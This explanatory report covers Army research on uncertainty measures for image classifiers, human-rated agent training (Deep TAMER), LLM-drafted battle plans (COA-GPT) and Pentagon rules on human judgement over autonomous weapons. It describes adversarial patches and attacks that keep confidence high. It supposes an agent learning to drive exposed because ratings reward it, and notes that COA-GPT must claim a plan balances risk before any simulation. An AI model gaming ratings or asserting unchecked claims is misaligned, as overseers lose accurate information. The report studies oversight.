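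The method relies on the fact that a network usually recognises a real truck from many parts of the picture, while a wrong answer often depends on a small area. Jha and colleagues gave the example of a sailing boat with a patch that makes a network classify it as a banana. When they masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the network classified many of the masked copies as a boat again. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster on the method, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on patched images.

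To test unfamiliar data, Jha and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of letters and clothes. Confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of digits, 26% of letters and 19% of clothes, so it would be a rough filter. If a system saw 900 digits and 100 letters and sent everything at or below 0.85 to a person, it would accept 26 letters. The person would have to check 344 pictures, including 270 digits.

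The researchers also tried four ways of altering images digitally and two kinds of printable patch, and confidence was low for most of the resulting examples. However, none of these existing attacks tried to keep the confidence high while changing the network's answer. In the paper's reviews, published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer warned that an attacker who knew about the method could produce adversarial examples with high confidence scores. Jha and colleagues acknowledged that attributions are open to attack, but argued that fooling a network and its confidence measure together is harder than fooling the network alone. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and distillation had also looked strong at this stage of testing.

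Another reviewer doubted that the method beat Platt scaling, an older technique that adjusts a network's probabilities using examples held out from training. The new method's main advantage is needing no such examples, but the reviewer pointed out that developers usually have them. An army that buys a finished model may not have them, so the advantage could matter more to ARL than to most users.

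Brian Jalaian, one of the ARL researchers, said in March 2020 that the measure would apply to command and control, precision fire and decision support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to building a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, includes it as one of several safeguards, to check a model while it runs. The guide adds that developers would have to justify the accuracy of the attributions, and would probably need a separate check on whether the surroundings are suitable for the system.

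### Evidential deep learning

Attribution-based confidence requires many runs of the network for each picture. Evidential deep learning builds a measure of uncertainty into the network, so one run is enough, but developers have to train the network for it. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). Lance Kaplan worked at ARL, which funded the research together with the UK Ministry of Defence.

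An ordinary classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1, so they can't distinguish a network that has strong evidence for several categories from one that has no evidence for any. In the evidential version, the network produces an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K categories. The other quantities follow from these amounts:

- S is the sum of (e_k + 1) over all the categories.
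- The belief in category k is e_k/S.
- The uncertainty is K/S.
- The probability of category k is (e_k + 1)/S.

The beliefs and the uncertainty always add up to 1. The table works through four cases with three categories.

| Evidence | S | Beliefs | Uncertainty | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 0, 0 | 15 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.87, 0.07, 0.07 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 15 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.2 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07 |
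| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 303 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

With no evidence, the probabilities are the same as with strong evidence for all three categories, but the uncertainty is 1 instead of 0.01. The answer can still be unclear when uncertainty is low. In the second case, the uncertainty is only 0.2, but the network cannot tell the first two categories apart. A soldier using such a system would need to see both the uncertainty and the probabilities.

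Training rewards the network for producing evidence only when it helps. For each picture, the error is the sum over all categories of

(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1),

where p_k is the probability of category k, and y_k is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. Evidence of 12, 0, 0 gives an error of about 0.04 if the first category is right and 1.64 if it is wrong. No evidence gives 0.83 either way. A network that often gets a certain kind of picture wrong therefore does better by producing little evidence for it. Sensoy and colleagues also added a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong categories, which they phased in over the first ten rounds of training.

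The evidential network was about as accurate as a standard network on digits (99.3% against 99.4%) and more accurate on colour photographs in five categories (83% against 76%). When the researchers gradually turned a handwritten 1 on its side, the standard network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, with high confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. It was also much less confident than rival methods about kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as letters after training on digits, or photographs from five categories after training on five others.

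Sensoy and colleagues also reported better "endurance against adversarial perturbations", but the evidence is weaker. They tested only the fast gradient sign method, an attack designed to be fast rather than strong. Another method classified more digits correctly under this attack, but it was overconfident when it was wrong, while the evidential network gave its wrong answers high uncertainty. As in the work on attribution-based confidence, the researchers did not try an attack designed to produce a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

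The word "evidence" is also misleading, because it suggests that the network counts relevant observations. Training pictures are labeled with the right category but not the right amount of evidence, so the network can only learn whatever amount gives the lowest error. If developers double the training set with more pictures of the same kind, the error and the penalty both roughly double, so the best amount of evidence for each picture stays about the same, even though uncertainty due to a lack of data ought to shrink. An uncertainty of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of anything, but the number can still help to rank pictures from familiar to strange.

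Later researchers have raised related objections. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes a critique which concluded that a sister method, which predicts quantities instead of categories, was a useful rule of thumb and not an exact measure of uncertainty. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) questioned parts of the original design, including the second term in the error, which can encourage overconfidence, and the use of K in the uncertainty formula. Because of K, evidence of 12 for one category gives an uncertainty of 0.2 with three categories but 0.45 with ten. The paper relaxed these settings and kept the basic approach. This may improve the results, but it doesn't give the network a way to learn the right amount of evidence.

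### Robustness research since 2020

As of 2025, no general defence kept image classifiers accurate against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Research on uncertainty has moved closer to practical decisions. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) extends evidential deep learning to decisions in which some errors are more serious than others, such as a vehicle mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

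Of ARL's alliances, Cyber Security has the clearest recent plans in this area. Its 2026 aim is to reduce the need for retraining when attacks change. This is more realistic than expecting one defence to last, because attackers will adapt. The datasets and simulations that ArtIAMAS is planning would also be useful for testing hostile inputs.

Better testing of existing defences may matter more than developing another one. Researchers outside ARL were able to find the flaws in both distillation and the output codes because the methods were public. A defence on a vehicle in service would probably be secret, so the Army would need its own skilled attackers to test it, with full knowledge of how it works and no stake in its success.

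## Human correction and approval of autonomous systems

Since no defence stops every bad input, ARL has also studied how people can correct a machine's behaviour or reject its plans. In the Deep TAMER project, a person trains an agent by rating its actions. In the COA-GPT project, a language model drafts battle plans for a commander to revise and approve.

### Training an agent with ratings

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) describes a form of human-guided machine learning for agents that take raw images as input. It adapts an older method, TAMER, that had worked only on simple tasks.

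A person watches the agent and gives it good or bad ratings as it acts. A neural network learns to predict the rating for each action the agent could take, and the agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. After a rating h, training reduces

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²,

where Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted rating for action a in situation s, and w reflects how likely it is that the person meant the rating for that action.

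The weight is needed because people take time to react. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a rating refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. Their agent acted about 20 times a second, so each rating applied to about 76 actions, many of them irrelevant. Over hundreds of ratings, the agent comes to predict higher ratings for the actions that regularly come before praise.

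Two techniques made the training fast. Before anyone gave a rating, the researchers trained part of the network to compress each pair of game images from 51,200 numbers to 100. The software also stored every rating and learned from it repeatedly.

The researchers tested the method on the Atari game Bowling, which has a maximum score of 270. Several standard learning methods had scored 35 to 70 after days of training. Nine people each played two games, practised giving ratings for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Nine people also used the original TAMER for 15 minutes, and their agents learned nothing useful.

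These results suggest that people can teach a skill they don't have, as long as they recognise good performance. Deep TAMER needed thousands of steps and no simulator during training. The closest alternative at the time, in which people compared examples of an agent's behaviour, needed about 10 million steps in a simulator.

However, bowling is unusually easy to judge. The trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the important action, and then rated the result. A soldier training a scout vehicle might reward it for driving quickly and smoothly along a ridge, without noticing that an enemy could see it the whole way. The vehicle would then learn to drive along ridges, because the network predicts approval and has no measure of whether the approval was deserved. The agent also chooses actions based only on the next rating it predicts, so it can't learn to accept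 a poor rating now for a better outcome later.

The experiment also used only one game with four possible actions, which is far from the realistic conditions that the National Academies panel wanted for such research.

### Correcting robots in the field

By 2025, ARL was applying human-guided machine learning to ground robots. Its *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) described work in two programmes, AI for Maneuver and Mobility (AIMM) and Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT).

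AIMM's manager, Udam Silva, said its vehicles could drive themselves through dense vegetation "at operational speeds". The programme was also working on behaviour that depends on the mission, such as staying under cover or keeping formation. Its researchers had demonstrated robots that talk with soldiers and report on battle damage in ordinary language.

The announcement gave no speeds, distances or failure rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable the driving and the damage reports were. Ordinary language makes a report easier to understand, but a fluent report can still be wrong, for example if the robot says a bridge has been destroyed when it is still standing.

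The HAT programme was building tools for planning, carrying out and reviewing missions. The tools lined up a robot's video with its position and timing data so that soldiers could work out when and why the robot departed from its plan. Soldiers could then correct the robot with human-guided machine learning.

Knowing why a robot made a mistake matters because ratings can't fix every fault. Suppose a robot that should follow a tree line drives into an open field. More training may help if it mistook branches for a wall, but if its satellite positioning was wrong, training it to behave differently could make it perform worse when the positioning works. A replay that shows both the camera view and the position data could help soldiers tell these cases apart.

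In September 2026 the Army Research Laboratory announced further advances in integration and communication for soldiers' autonomous systems. Even a perfect tool for detecting departures from a plan would not reveal that the plan itself was bad, so someone has to catch a bad plan before the mission starts.

### COA-GPT

In the Army, a course of action is a candidate plan that a commander compares with others before choosing. Staff officers usually take a long time to write one. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) drafted courses of action in seconds using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that could also read images.

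The process has five steps:

1. The researchers give the model instructions and short extracts from military doctrine, such as the types of attack and defence.
2. The commander supplies the objective, the terrain and the positions of both sides' forces.
3. The model drafts plans. Each has a name, a summary and one command for every friendly unit, either to move somewhere and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.
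4. The commander picks a plan, looks at it on a map and asks for changes in ordinary language.
5. Once the commander approves the plan, the software simulates it and reports the results.

Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* modified to represent a US Army attack across a river valley. The friendly side had 16 units, nine of them tank units, and the enemy had 17. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy, which defended fixed positions while its one aviation unit flew a set patrol.

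The score rose by 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. The researchers generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. They compared the results with:

- **Reinforcement learning**, in which software learns by trial and error over many simulated battles.
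- **Autocurriculum reinforcement learning**, the best earlier method for this scenario, which uses one human demonstration to set a series of increasingly hard exercises.
- **A human expert**, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

COA-GPT scored higher on average than all earlier AI methods when it used text alone and received no human feedback. The version that also used an image merely matched them until it received feedback. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4% below the human expert.

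COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback, while destroying about as many enemy units. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggested that the losses were high because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, while the other players could adjust throughout the battle.

The scoring makes these losses easy to overlook. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy unit and is then destroyed earns 10 points overall, while a unit that stays safely behind earns nothing. A commander who puts more weight on soldiers' lives could reasonably prefer a plan with a lower score.

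The benefit of human feedback is also less clear than it appears, because every plan received the same two instructions, which the researchers had written beforehand. The first was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send the scouts to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to attack the artillery. Neither included a request for fewer losses. The instructions covered a large part of a battle plan, so the improvement partly reflects the researchers' tactics. It shows that the model could follow directions, but not that a commander would notice what was wrong with a new plan.

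The experiment also does not measure how much time COA-GPT would save the Army, because the researchers did not time a human planning staff. It does show a big advantage over other software. The earlier method needed 112,000 simulated battles of training before it could play this scenario, while COA-GPT needed none and could adapt to new forces or terrain.

GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old, and current models would probably write better plans, so the scores are a poor guide to what the same approach could achieve today. But a newer model would not fix the order of steps 4 and 5. The commander approves the plan before seeing its simulated losses, and has only the map and the model's own summary to judge it by. The model's instructions require that summary to explain why the plan balances cost and risk, even though nobody has simulated the plan yet. Running the simulation first would be an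 easy improvement, though the accuracy of its estimates would depend on how well it models the enemy.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on human oversight of autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

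According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, this requirement means that a person must assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and judge that its use will be careful and lawful. The weapon can then operate by itself, because the requirement does not call for manual control or a person "in the loop" for each attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive also requires operators to have enough training to understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and that its controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand. A weapon that can't carry out an engagement as its commander intended must stop or prompt a person for further input, and it must be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks. Senior Department of Defense officials must also review some autonomous weapons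 before development and again before deployment.

According to an older edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer, developers have to test a system again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A soldier who retrains an armed robot between missions could therefore make its previous tests out of date. Deep TAMER's 15-minute training sessions would be much less useful if each one led to weeks of testing. The Army could allow such retraining only for unarmed functions, limit it to behaviour it has already tested, or find a way to repeat the tests quickly.

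On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Press coverage on 16 September still cited the 2023 version.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect service members if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he also asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems.

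Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would keep and expand the human judgement requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the systems, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

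### Approval at machine speed

The directive may not cover software like COA-GPT. The directive applies to weapon systems and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. COA-GPT is a planning aid, and a commander approves its output. But its plans can include commands for a particular unit to attack a particular enemy. If the Army sent those commands to robotic combat vehicles, the software would have proposed the targets and the commander would have approved them all at once.

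CSIS argued that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets by itself, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) preferred a smaller update to the existing definitions. Even the broader definition would leave out software whose plans need human approval, so what that approval involves matters a lot.

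Critics raised this problem on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) quoted Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it caused harm.

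The Pentagon's existing directive makes people responsible for judging how to use a weapon and requires training to help them do it. When the department updated the directive in 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said it was committed to using autonomous weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner". The department also treats speed as a military advantage. According to Oliverio, its 2023 AI strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI. CSIS argues more strongly for speed, saying that people can't process the amount of data involved and that Russia is already learning from its use of autonomous weapons.

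If software drafts plans faster, commanders can use the saved time to review them more carefully or to attack sooner. Suppose a commander has an hour before an attack, and the staff normally spends 50 minutes writing the plan, leaving ten minutes to check it. If software writes the plan in one minute, the commander could spend 59 minutes checking it, asking for alternatives and simulating them, or could approve it after a minute and attack 58 minutes early. Goecks and Waytowich expected a final plan to take a few minutes, including the commander's changes, and wanted armies to decide faster than their enemies. In a real battle, there would be strong pressure to attack sooner.

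A commander who approves a plan within seconds probably would not meet the directive's aim, except in a simple or familiar situation. The commander has to check separate commands for sixteen units and consider civilians, the enemy's likely response and the chance that the information is wrong. But a hurried approval might technically comply, because the directive sets no minimum time and, as the Arms Control Association notes, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no clear definition.

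Researchers could test whether human approval catches flawed plans by giving commanders a mixture of sound plans and plans with known flaws, varying the time available, and counting how many flawed plans they reject. If 20 of 100 plans had a serious flaw and commanders under time pressure approved 18 of those 20, their approval would provide little protection, even if the Army recorded it carefully. If they rejected 18 when given ten minutes, the Army would have good evidence for requiring that much time. ARL's base-defence experiment used a similar design to study trust, but the COA-GPT study did not.

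### From research to fielded systems

The Army and the Pentagon are moving quickly to use more autonomous systems. In October 2026 the Army announced its own autonomous warfare command and ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*. Myers (2026) reported in *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* that the command also plans to make buying such systems simpler.

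Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up a larger Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the drone efforts of all the services, each of which will create a component for it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress before the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

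The command's official mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not mention testing or human judgement, but this is weak evidence about the command's priorities, because mission statements are short and the directive applies anyway. However, the schedule leaves less than a year to write doctrine and create career paths for the people who will supervise these systems.

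ARL's HAT tools are already meant to record what a robot did and why, which is close to what the Senate draft would require. The same records could provide the reliability data that the Fort Carson trial lacked. ARL's work on human-guided machine learning could help units correct robots without waiting for the manufacturer, if the Army can solve the retesting problem.

There is little public evidence that any of this has reached soldiers' equipment. Researchers tested Deep TAMER and COA-GPT in games, and ARL's 2025 announcement describes demonstrations and tools in development. The clearest route into service is AIMM's work with Overland AI, a company that makes self-driving systems for off-road vehicles. The two have developed hardware and software for military and civilian use, but the announcement does not identify any Army vehicle that uses them. It is also unclear whether ARL's methods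 have influenced the official tests that autonomous weapons must pass.
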